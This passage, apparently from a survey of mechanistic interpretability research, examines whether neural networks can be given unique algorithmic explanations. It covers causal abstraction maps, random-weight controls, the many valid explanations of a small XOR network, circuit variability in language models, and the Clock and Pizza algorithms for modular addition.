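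Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues that comes closer to this. In one of its tasks, a language model had to judge whether a price lies between two numbers. Changing the currency from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira doesn't affect the comparison, but it might still confuse the model. Huang and colleagues used only linear maps to locate the variables of an algorithm inside the model, then used those variables to predict how the model would do on such variants. Roughly speaking, the model answered correctly when it had matched the new input to the right parts of the algorithm. We would not expect a map that had merely supplied the answers on familiar inputs to help predict the model's mistakes on new ones.

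Narrow inputs can also mislead us when the map is as simple as possible. Imagine a two-input circuit that copies the first input to a middle unit and then copies the middle unit to the output. The second input has no effect. Suppose we test the circuit only with equal inputs, 0 0 and 1 1, and someone proposes that the circuit copies the *second* input.

| Inputs | Middle unit | Output | Output if the circuit copied the second input |
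|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The false proposal passes every test in the first two rows. It also passes if we overwrite the middle unit, because the output follows that unit under either account. Only unequal inputs reveal the mistake. Banning non-linear maps or penalizing complexity would not help, because the map just pairs each variable with a single unit.

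We could make the proposal's predictions correct by adding the condition "provided that the inputs are equal". An explanation that holds only for typical inputs may be acceptable, since many networks have mechanisms that break down on unusual ones. But even when the inputs are equal, this proposal identifies the wrong one as the cause.

### The dead salmon

Another safeguard is to run the same analysis on a network that can't contain the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and asked it to judge their emotions. Under the standard analysis of the time, some brain regions appeared to respond. The researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for their number, so some came out positive by chance.

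The paper proposes comparing a trained network with copies that have the same structure but random weights. Suppose the search for an alignment map gives a higher IIA on the trained network than on each of 20 random copies. If training had made no difference, the chance of the trained network coming first out of 21 would be about 4.8%, just under the usual 5% threshold. In Pythia's case, the eight-layer map's result on familiar names would fail this test, since the untrained model also scored nearly 100%. The result with new names would do much better.

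Besides using fully random weights as a comparison, researchers can randomise a single block of layers, apply a random rotation to the hidden states, shuffle the correct answers or use a partly trained snapshot. Each comparison tests a different alternative explanation. For example, randomising only one block can help show whether the effect depends on what that block learned.

The salmon analogy is imperfect because a random network does carry information about its input. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the salmon's "responses", but not a perfect match found with a flexible map in a random network. That match is real, but it is not evidence that the network performs the algorithm.

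*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this kind of control a low bar. A trained network can beat every random copy and still match two incompatible algorithms. For example, the non-linear map matched each network with a built-in algorithm to both the right algorithm and the wrong one. Comparison with random copies could help show that training created something relevant, but not which of the two algorithms it created.

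### Implementation without explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They are inclined to say that a network implements an algorithm if *any* reversible map makes the algorithm a causal abstraction of it, which would mean that a network satisfying the theorem's assumptions implements every algorithm for its task. They take this position because they regard causal explanation as knowing what would happen if something changed, and the map provides that knowledge. For each change to the algorithm's variables, it gives a change to the network with the matching effect, and we can alter one variable while leaving the others alone. On this view, the theorem describes a way to control a network in terms that people understand.

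They compare it with a family of results that researchers usually present as encouraging. In 1970, for instance, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. In such results, as in the argument from success, successful behaviour implies something about what is inside the agent. But the results don't restrict the map between the agent's states and the supposed model, so they don't show how the agent stores the model or whether it represents anything.

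Geiger and colleagues therefore see the main task as telling good explanations from poor ones, largely by how well they predict new cases. If a child solves the sameness puzzle with shapes and faces by making two comparisons, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we would expect the child to solve it with shapes and arrows too. That prediction depends on the arrows reaching the same inner state that handled the faces. If the map doesn't fit how the system works, we have little reason to expect that they will. Geiger and colleagues think linear maps may be useful because they stay close to how networks process information, but that the right restriction on maps may differ between brains and artificial networks, and from task to task.

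They acknowledge that many people will feel that M\* does not implement the algorithm with two comparisons. They think that it does, and that people feel otherwise because saying so explains little about how M\* succeeds. But this answer makes "the network implements this algorithm" almost uninformative. If a network satisfies the other assumptions, its success alone implies that it implements this algorithm and every rival algorithm. So if someone asks which of the two algorithms Sutter and colleagues built into a network, the answer is that it implements both.

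Our ability to control a network's answers is also weaker evidence than it seems for the claim that the network performs the algorithm. A researcher who can write any hidden state into a network can make it give any answer it is capable of giving. In the recipe with 4,080 invented codes, we had to know the algorithm's answer before we could choose the hidden state, so our control came from our knowledge of the algorithm and of which hidden states produce which answers.

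A stricter definition would let us say that M\* lacks the second comparison, but it would need a principled limit on maps, and nobody has yet supplied one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that even someone who believes each network has one true algorithm needs evidence to single out that algorithm.

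## One small XOR network with more than 45,000 explanations

XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute it. The network was small enough to search exhaustively, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output. Each explanation had to consist of ordinary logic gates tied to particular units, which excluded anything like the reversible maps in Sutter and colleagues' theorem. Even so, 45,702 explanations passed the tests that researchers normally use.

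Some researchers who reverse-engineer networks first look for the parts responsible for a behaviour and then ask what those parts compute. Others start with an algorithm and look for where the network might run it, as Geiger and colleagues did with the sameness task. Méloux and colleagues tried both approaches.

### Parts first

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components said to be responsible for a behaviour. The researchers tested every possible circuit in the XOR network by deleting all the other units and connections and running what was left. They found 85 perfect circuits, meaning ones that still computed XOR without a mistake.

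They then searched each perfect circuit layer by layer for a logic gate to describe each unit. A gate outputs 0 or 1, but a unit's activation can be any number, so each reading needs a cut-off above which the unit counts as 1. The perfect circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total.

The paper lists some readings in full for a second network of the same size. Two units in that network's first hidden layer, called P and Q here, respond most strongly when neither input is 1 and least strongly when both are.

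| Inputs | P's activation | Q's activation | P and Q, first reading | P and Q, second reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | above 0.321 | above 0.693 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | −0.003 to 0.321 | 0.230 to 0.693 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | below −0.003 | below 0.230 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The first reading uses a low cut-off for P and a high one for Q, so P means "not both" and Q means "neither". The second uses a high cut-off for P and a low one for Q, so P means "neither" and Q means "not both". A unit R in the next layer computes "if P, then Q" on the first reading and "if Q, then P" on the second. Either way, R is 1, 0 and 1 in the three rows. The output unit negates R, giving 0, 1 and 0, which is XOR.

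### Algorithm first

There are 56 ways to build XOR from AND, OR and NOT with formulas up to three gates deep, if we ignore the order of inputs to a gate. In the first network, Méloux and colleagues tested two of them:

- "at least one, but not both", or (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B);
- "only A, or only B", or (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A).

| Inputs A, B | At least one | Not both | Only A | Only B | XOR |
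|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They used interchange interventions to test every possible assignment of the intermediate values to groups of units. Not counting redundant versions, 159 assignments had an IIA of 100%, including some for each of the two algorithms.

The two algorithms are incompatible accounts of the steps, because the first has the same intermediate values for (0, 1) and (1, 0) and the second has different ones. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0), swapping "at least one" should change nothing, because it is 1 in both runs. Swapping "only B" should change both that value and the answer from 1 to 0. Swapping a single group of units can't both change the answer and leave it the same, so the two values must belong to different groups.

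The network could pass both tests because each test intervened only on the units assigned to the algorithm being tested. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter requirement that an explanation account for all the units and give a causal reason for leaving any out.

### How different are the explanations?

Almost all of the 45,702 explanations come from the parts-first search, which did not use swaps. It compared each reading only with combinations of activations that occur on ordinary inputs, and a swap can create others. Suppose we give the second network the input (1, 1) but overwrite P with its activation on (0, 0), so that P is high and Q is low. Under both readings, P now counts as 1 and Q as 0. Under the first, "if P, then Q" is false, so R is 0 and the output should be 1. Under the second, "if Q, then P" is true, so R is 1 and the output should be 0.

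The readings make opposite predictions, so at most one can be right. When Méloux and colleagues tested this whole network with swaps, the matches included the second reading but not the first.

Some readings differ even less. If we keep the first reading's labels for P and Q but use another cut-off for R, we can describe R as either "not P" or "neither P nor Q". These two gates disagree only when P is 0 and Q is 1. That never happens, because it would require both of the network's inputs to be 1 and neither to be 1.

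Only four of the 56 formulas matched the second network under swaps, and all four are versions of "at least one, but not both". Two of them check "at least one" twice. Within each pair, reversing the 0s and 1s of one formula's intermediate values gives the other formula, much as the same voltages can be read as AND or OR. The swaps therefore left one basic idea for this network, compared with two for the first, but "at least one" could still be assigned to either of two units.

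The count of more than 45,000 explanations combines several kinds of disagreement. Two explanations may label the same states differently, place the same step in different units, or propose different steps, and only the last is a disagreement about the algorithm.

### Larger networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on networks trained to compute various gates. As they increased each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the parts-first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first method. These counts exclude networks in which they found no explanation. The parts-first counts are too low because the researchers had to skip the densest circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match under swaps, and none had exactly one reading in the parts-first search.

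Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left fewer spare units. The decrease was statistically significant up to four gates, but adding a fifth and sixth made no clear difference.

Other changes to training helped less. Adding noise to the inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the average number of readings per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. Training for longer, to a much lower error, modestly reduced the number of matching algorithms. Even untrained networks that computed a gate by chance had several explanations.

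The largest network they tried distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s. They could search only its last few layers, which had three units each, and found 3,209 working circuits there. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could therefore continue in at least 3,209 ways.

### Different circuits in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can run an automatic search several times and compare the results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) did this with five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. In the copying task, the prompt contains a sequence like A B C D, some unrelated words, and then A B C, and the model should continue with D. The search removes a connection if replacing its signal with one from a corrupted prompt barely changes the output.

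The task stayed the same, but the words came from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture of all four. Three samples for each condition gave 75 circuits. In the largest model, circuits from different bands shared on average 37% of the connections found in either one, compared with 39% for circuits from the same band.

Makou and colleagues concluded that the differences between circuits mostly did not reflect different computations. When they added connections found in only one band's circuit to the core that all the circuits shared, accuracy on the other bands improved 81–97% as much as accuracy on that band. In the four larger models, the connections shared by at least three of the five conditions were enough to achieve nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

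They also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers on two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and answering from a memorised table after a different cue. In six of them, disabling one group of components mainly impaired copying, and disabling another mainly impaired the memorised answers. The circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 21%, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

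Some of their other evidence is weaker. Swapping hidden states between bands almost always carried over the source's answer, but the swaps took place in late layers, where a state may contain little more than the word to be copied. The circuits also weren't fully interchangeable: in the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92% on common words, while those found with common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits.

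### Do the circuits make the same mistakes?

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about GPT-2 small, an older language model. The task was to identify the indirect object of a sentence, as in the example about Juana, Kristi and the mango. Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts would file the same technical explanation with a regulator, so he varied the analysts' choices, such as how to score connections, what to replace them with and how to measure success. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit.

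| | Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Model | five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| What changed | words in the prompts | mainly the method of analysis |
| Typical overlap between circuits | 37–76% | 4% |
| Accuracy of the circuits | at least 80% of the model's, except in the smallest model | 51–95%, depending on size |

Mahale also found that the circuits did not succeed on the same examples. The evidence is *Cohen's kappa*, which measures how far two sets of answers agree beyond what chance would produce:

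κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On 60% of examples, Mahale's circuits agreed about whether the answer was right, but their kappa was only 0.015.

The same correction weakens one of Makou and colleagues' arguments. In the four larger Pythia models, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 78–93% of examples. The circuits' average accuracy in those models was 88–96%. If two circuits are each right 88% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 0.88² + 0.12², or 79%, of examples. At 96% accuracy, the figure is 92%. So high agreement by itself isn't evidence that the circuits work the same way.

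Mahale's low kappa isn't decisive evidence that the model has several mechanisms either. About a third of the circuits had only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, and the smallest circuits were right about half the time, as often as guessing between two names would be. Such circuits hardly contain a mechanism for the task, so they can't show that the model has several. Kappa also stayed below 0.05 for the largest circuits, which were right about 95% of the time. Their mistakes fell on different examples, but that could happen if the circuits shared a main mechanism and lacked different minor connections.

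Both studies may therefore be right, since they varied different things. Changing the words seems to change which of several workable connections the search keeps, while changing the method of analysis can change much more, including whether the circuit does the task. Even among circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs of Mahale's analyses differed on whether the important components were mainly in early, middle or late layers. These differences concern where the components are, and neither study compared rival algorithms for its task.

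### Scar or Simba?

In 2026, the AI company Goodfire asked a language model a riddle whose answer is Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*. When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba" instead, but removing 18 random neurons had little effect. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how much of such a group is necessary. Yavuz used smaller models and different groups of 12 neurons. Each group has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test every subset.

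One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. Changing four neurons was enough to make one model prefer "Simba". The other two models required changes to seven and eight neurons.

Across similar questions on various subjects, the full group of neurons changed the model's preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of those, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. This was more common when the model had been less sure of its answer, though Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

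Separate subsets of neurons needn't carry out separate algorithms. The neurons' effects roughly added up, so if a total effect of 4 is enough to change the answer, any subset whose effects add up to at least 4 can change it. The question of which subset is *the* mechanism then has no good answer, even if all the neurons contribute to the same step.

Yavuz also found 12 neurons that the model depended on to answer questions about capital cities, though there was no sign that they stored anything about Paris in particular. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because the neurons had nearly the same values every time.

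### Twins that no behavioural trial can separate

If so many explanations can fit, it would help to know in advance which claims an experiment can settle. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) begins with two tiny networks that behave identically. Each has four units that are either on or off, and the input is the starting state of unit 1.

The first network is *recurrent*, meaning that signals travel in loops. Each unit receives signals from the other three and should switch on if an odd number of them are on. The four units get this right 78%, 80%, 83% and 85% of the time. The output is the state of unit 1 two steps later. By then, the starting states of units 2, 3 and 4 have each been counted twice, so they don't affect whether the total is odd or even. The output therefore depends only on the input and the units' errors.

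The second network is a chain without loops. Unit 2 copies unit 1 and unit 3 copies unit 2, each correctly 69.7% of the time. The output is the state of unit 3 after two steps.

For a unit that is right with probability p, the useful quantity is 2p − 1, because these values multiply when errors combine. The recurrent network gives

0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 ≈ 0.155,

and the chain gives 0.394 × 0.394 ≈ 0.155. In both networks, the output therefore equals the input 57.8% of the time. No number of trials that set the input and read the output after two steps can tell them apart. The match holds only for that delay, but He and colleagues proved that every recurrent network has such a twin for any delay one chooses.

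Recording unit 2 after one step distinguishes the recurrent network from the chain. Unit 2's state depends on units 1, 3 and 4 in the recurrent network, but only on unit 1 in the chain. For half of the 16 possible starting states, unit 2 is more likely to be on in one network and off in the other. Even with a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, each trial multiplies the odds in favour of the true network by about 1.19 on average, so the odds reach 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials.

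### The price of a claim

The twins are two known candidates, but a claim about a real network usually has countless ways to be false. He and colleagues consider the false case that is hardest to distinguish from the truth. Let θ be the network's actual mechanism and θ′ a mechanism that would make the claim false. An experimenter can choose among several kinds of trial a, using each for a share wₐ of the total. The *information distance* is

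D\* = max over w of [min over θ′ of Σₐ wₐ KL(Pₐ ‖ P′ₐ)].

Pₐ and P′ₐ are the probabilities of the trial's possible results under θ and θ′. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of the factor by which one trial multiplies the odds of θ over θ′. So D\* is the evidence per trial against the alternative that is hardest to rule out, when the trials are chosen as well as possible.

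If D\* is zero, as with the twins when we read only the output, no amount of data can establish the claim. Otherwise, a test that wrongly accepts a false claim with probability at most α, and is sure to accept this true one eventually, needs on average at least

ln(1/α) / D\*

trials. He and colleagues also describe tests that come close to this minimum when α is very small, without knowing the mechanism in advance.

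Suppose we claim that swapping a certain group of components transfers the answer more than 90% of the time, and we accept a 5% risk of error. The closest false case is a rate of exactly 90%. If the true rate is 95%, D\* is about 0.017, and we need at least 180 trials. If the true rate is 91%, D\* is about 0.0006, and we need at least 5,200. Reducing the gap between the true rate and 90% from five percentage points to one therefore requires almost 30 times as many trials.

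### One attention head or five

He and colleagues applied this to *attention heads*, the components of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. They compared ten versions of a Pythia model with about 160 million weights, which differed only in the random choices made in training. All ten were 91–99% accurate on the indirect-object task. In each, they looked for the smallest set of heads that transferred the answer in more than 90% of swaps. Two versions needed only one head, four needed two, and three needed three. In the last version, no pair was enough, and the smallest set they found had five heads.

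Such numbers can also change while a single model trains. In one run, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onwards, but the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. Part of this variation comes from the 90% threshold, since a head counts as enough if it works in 91% of swaps but not if it works in 89%. Five heads might also do together what one head does elsewhere, so we can't tell from the number of heads whether the algorithm differs.

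The researchers next tested seven larger models, with up to 7.6 billion weights. Before each test, they registered claims such as "at most three heads are enough" and predicted how many trials each would need. Of the 223 claims tested, 220 passed, after between 32 and about 45,000 trials. For 89% of those that passed, the number of trials fell within the predicted range. By contrast, estimating success rates from 100 prompts can be unreliable. In one experiment with GPT-2 models, that method accepted 38% of claims that were false by half a percentage point.

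These claims avoid the problem of multiple explanations because they don't require a unique one. "Some set of at most three heads is enough" remains true if 20 different sets are enough. Showing that no smaller set is enough takes much more computation, because every smaller set has to fail. Ruling out all pairs of heads took 100,000 to 300,000 trials per model.

None of the 220 claims names an algorithm. To certify that a network uses column addition rather than rounding, someone would first have to specify which mechanisms count as column addition, including which alignment maps to allow.

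### Can several explanations coexist?

A pragmatic reply is that we don't need a single explanation. Philosophers such as Bas van Fraassen have argued that whether an explanation is good depends on what someone wants it for. If several explanations each predict what a network does and let us control it, perhaps we can keep them all.

Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute about whether an explanation must reflect how a network usually works. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention can activate a normally dormant pathway, and that an explanation based on it would then misdescribe the network's usual behaviour. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied, in part, that such explanations still predict and control what the network does. Both points can be true, because an engineer who wants to change the output may not care whether the network normally uses that pathway.

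Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't remove the need for such a reply. Méloux and colleagues could not use simplicity to narrow the explanations to one in their experiments, and they doubt that having one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different account.

They also mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which seem to describe different underlying things but give the same predictions. This comparison fits explanations that differ only in their labels, but not the two readings of P and Q, because those disagree about what happens after a swap. Anyone who wants to control the network by changing P has to choose between them, so at least one fails the pragmatic standard.

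How many explanations survive therefore depends on which predictions we care about and have tested. One of Mahale's analyses might attribute GPT-2's choice of names mainly to early layers, and another to late layers. This conflict doesn't matter if we only want to know how often the model picks the right name, but it does if we want to correct a mistake by editing a few layers, because each account implies a different edit. Either edit might work, if the model has more than one usable route. If only one works, the other account has failed by the pragmatist's own standard.

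## Modular addition: networks that reach the same answers by different algorithms

On a 12-hour clock, a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1. This is *modular addition*, written 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12), which means adding the numbers and starting again from 0 on reaching 12. Researchers have trained many small networks to do this, usually with a prime number such as 59 or 113 in place of 12. The network receives two numbers, a and b, and scores every possible answer c. Its answer is the c with the highest score. With 113 numbers there are only 12,769 possible pairs, so researchers can test the network on all of them. As with XOR, even if the network gets every pair right, researchers can't tell from the answers alone how it finds them.

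### Adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a small transformer that they had trained on 30% of the questions for 113. They concluded that it places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the number a has the coordinates (cos wa, sin wa). The network can then find the coordinates of the sum from two identities:

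cos(wa + wb) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin(wa + wb) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

On a clock with 12 numbers, w is 30°. If 0 is at 0°, then 10 is at 300°, with coordinates (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90°, with coordinates (0, 1). The identities give

0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30°, the position of 1. Each candidate c gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)). Here the right answer scores 1, and its neighbours, 0 and 2, score 0.87.

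With 113 numbers on one circle, the neighbours would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's score of 1. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the network solves this by using several circles at once. On a circle of *frequency* k, consecutive numbers are k steps apart instead of one. Nanda and colleagues' network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

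A sum of such cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the network's error, but removing everything except those five reduced the error by 70%.

The network had first answered its training questions by memorising them. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, the angle method gradually took over, while the error on the training questions stayed flat. Accuracy on new questions rose sharply only after that, a delay known as *grokking*. So nobody could have told from the network's success on the training questions that its mechanism was changing.

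### Averaging instead of adding

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this method the Clock algorithm and found an alternative. They compared two transformers trained on addition modulo 59. One had an ordinary attention layer, which can multiply because the weight it gives to each input depends on the inputs. The other had an attention layer that always gave both inputs equal weight, so it could only add their points.

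The second network also put the numbers on circles, but seemed to use the *Pizza algorithm*, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers. For 10 and 3 on the 12-number clock, the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15°. All other pairs that add up to 1 on this clock, such as 0 and 1 or 5 and 8, have midpoints on the same line through the centre, at 15° or 195°. Doubling either angle gives 30°, the position of 1.

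To double the angle, the network can use the fact that |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. If the midpoint is (x, y), it calculates

|x| − |y| and (|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2.

For 10 and 3, these are 0.18 and 0.09, which give a point at about 27°. The closest number is 1. A network whose units replace negative numbers with zero can easily compute an absolute value, because it needs only two units to do so. Trained networks use a more complicated approximation based on the same principle.

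| Step | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Place 10 and 3 on the circle | 300° and 90° | 300° and 90° |
| Combine them | multiply coordinates: 30° | take the midpoint: 15° |
| Double the angle | not needed | about 27° |
| Scores for 0, 1 and 2 | 0.87, 1.00, 0.87 | 0.18, 0.21, 0.17 |

The Pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 0 and 6, although the sums are different. With a prime number of positions, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. A network can compensate by using more circles, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one may not be on another.

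### Telling Clock from Pizza

Zhong and colleagues needed measurements to distinguish the algorithms in equally accurate networks. One measurement, *gradient symmetricity*, compares the effects of slightly moving each input's point. The Pizza algorithm uses only the midpoint between the two points, so moving either point by a given amount has the same effect. Under the Clock algorithm, the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is, so the two effects usually differ. The similarity between the effects was 99% in the network with fixed attention and 33% in the ordinary one.

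They also measured how much the score of the right answer depends on the distance between the inputs. In the Pizza algorithm, this score is roughly proportional to the midpoint's distance from the centre, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. The right answer to 0 + 1 therefore scores almost four times as high as the right answer to 10 + 3, although both answers are 1. In the Clock algorithm the two scores are equal. *Distance irrelevance* is

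average spread of scores among pairs with the same difference / spread among all pairs.

Distance irrelevance was 0.17 in the network with fixed attention and 0.85 in the ordinary one. Zhong and colleagues consider values up to 0.4 typical of Pizza and higher values typical of Clock.

An intervention supported these labels. When the researchers removed all but one circle from the network with fixed attention, its accuracy fell to 33% overall and to zero for certain differences between the inputs. The ordinary network's accuracy with one circle did not depend on the difference.

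The researchers also compared each algorithm's formula with the scores from the network with fixed attention, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation, and the Clock formula for 75%. A fairly good fit to a formula is therefore weak evidence that a network uses that algorithm, unless someone has also tested a rival formula.

Zhong and colleagues mixed fixed and ordinary attention in varying proportions to see what determines which algorithm a network learns. More ordinary attention shifted networks from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed more of it to switch. They suggest that a wider network benefits more from its other layers, which compute absolute values more easily than products. Some networks fell in between, perhaps because they used Clock on some circles and Pizza on others.

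These trained networks are an example of multiple realisability, but two algorithms don't cover all of them. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, and how those networks add is still largely unexplained.

### One template for both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. They compare this to breadth-first search, which explores a network of connections by visiting all the nearest points before any farther ones. Programmers can store the list of points to visit in different ways and still be using the same algorithm.

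The template comes from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The numbers 3, 10, 17 and so on meet the first condition, and 10, 23, 36 and so on meet the second, but only 10 meets both.

A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to divide by, but circles of different frequencies can provide approximate clues. At frequency 14, numbers that are 8 apart land almost in the same place, because 8 × 14 is 112, one step short of a full turn. A neuron responding to that part of the circle might respond to 107, 2, 10, 18 and 26. At frequency 35, numbers that are 42 apart land close together, so another neuron might respond to 39, 81, 10, 52 and 94. Again, only 10 is in both groups. Actual neurons respond to much larger groups, so a network needs more than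 two frequencies.

McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed for a clear winner grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The Clock and Pizza networks they trained followed this pattern, as did simpler networks without attention. With 66 numbers, which do allow exact groups, networks tended to use the frequencies that produce them. The template therefore makes predictions of its own, but it doesn't predict which sums a network will get wrong if we leave it only one circle, since that depends on how the network combines the two inputs.

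Later in 2025, some of the same researchers questioned whether the two kinds of network combine their inputs differently at all. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. They grouped the neurons after the attention layer by frequency and plotted the values each group receives. If the attention layer had added the angles, the points should all lie on the rim of a circle. In both networks they filled a disc, as midpoints do. The researchers concluded that both kinds of network use the same algorithm, and that the Clock circuit, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not arise naturally.

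This is good evidence against the claim that the attention layer has already added the angles, but it doesn't explain the other differences Zhong and colleagues measured. An ordinary attention layer can give the two points unequal weights that change with the input, so both networks could fill a disc while combining the points in different ways. Nanda and colleagues had also made a weaker claim, that the attention layer and the neurons after it together find the sum of the angles. A disc after the attention layer is compatible with that claim.

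### Shuffling five cups

A similar dispute arose over networks that combine *permutations*, or rearrangements. Five cups in a row, for example, can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing one rearrangement after another always has the same result as some single rearrangement. The network receives two rearrangements and must output the combined one.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks multiply *matrices*, square tables of numbers. One can assign a matrix ρ(a) to each shuffle a so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. The network would look up the matrices for a and b, multiply them, and give each candidate c the score

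tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹),

where tr adds up the numbers on the diagonal. The score is highest when c is the combined shuffle, because the product is then the matrix that changes nothing. Rotations around a circle can be written as matrices too, so the Clock algorithm is a special case.

In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, two sets of matrices accounted for 85% of the variation in the output scores. The researchers could also recover ρ(a)ρ(b), the product of the matrices for the two inputs, from the network's neurons. When they removed the part of the neurons' activity that matched the main product, the error rose from almost zero to a level worse than guessing.

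Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks of the same design on the same task and reached a different conclusion. They found neurons that test simple facts about the combined shuffle, such as whether it moves the cup from place 5 to place 1. That happens only if the place where the first shuffle puts the cup is the place from which the second shuffle takes a cup to place 1. One type of neuron gives the five places these values:

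| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The neuron takes the value of the place whose cup the second shuffle moves to place 1, and subtracts the value of the place where the first shuffle puts the cup from place 5. The result is zero if the places match, which means that the combined shuffle moves the cup from place 5 to place 1. The neuron also outputs zero if the result is negative, so a second neuron with the signs reversed is needed to distinguish those cases from a match. There are 25 such facts, one for each pair of starting and final places, and together they identify the combined shuffle. Mathematicians call the set of shuffles that share such a fact a *coset*.

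Stander and colleagues tested this account on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of the values for both shuffles left accuracy at 100%, while reversing it for only one reduced accuracy to zero. They also changed the neurons to output absolute values, so that a single neuron could detect every mismatch, and the error fell. Of the two accounts, only the coset account predicts this. They argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication would fit cosets equally well, and they could not reproduce the rest.

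The two accounts are closely related. We can write a shuffle as a five-by-five table, with a 1 wherever a cup moves from the column's place to the row's place and a 0 everywhere else. The 25 coset facts are the entries of this table, and Chughtai and colleagues' main matrices are a compressed, four-by-four version of it. A network that had computed all 25 facts would therefore contain the product of the matrices, whether or not it had multiplied them. Multiplying the tables means adding up five products for each entry, while the coset neurons compare two places by subtraction. Recovering the product from the neurons does not show which method the network used.

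### An explanation as a proof of accuracy

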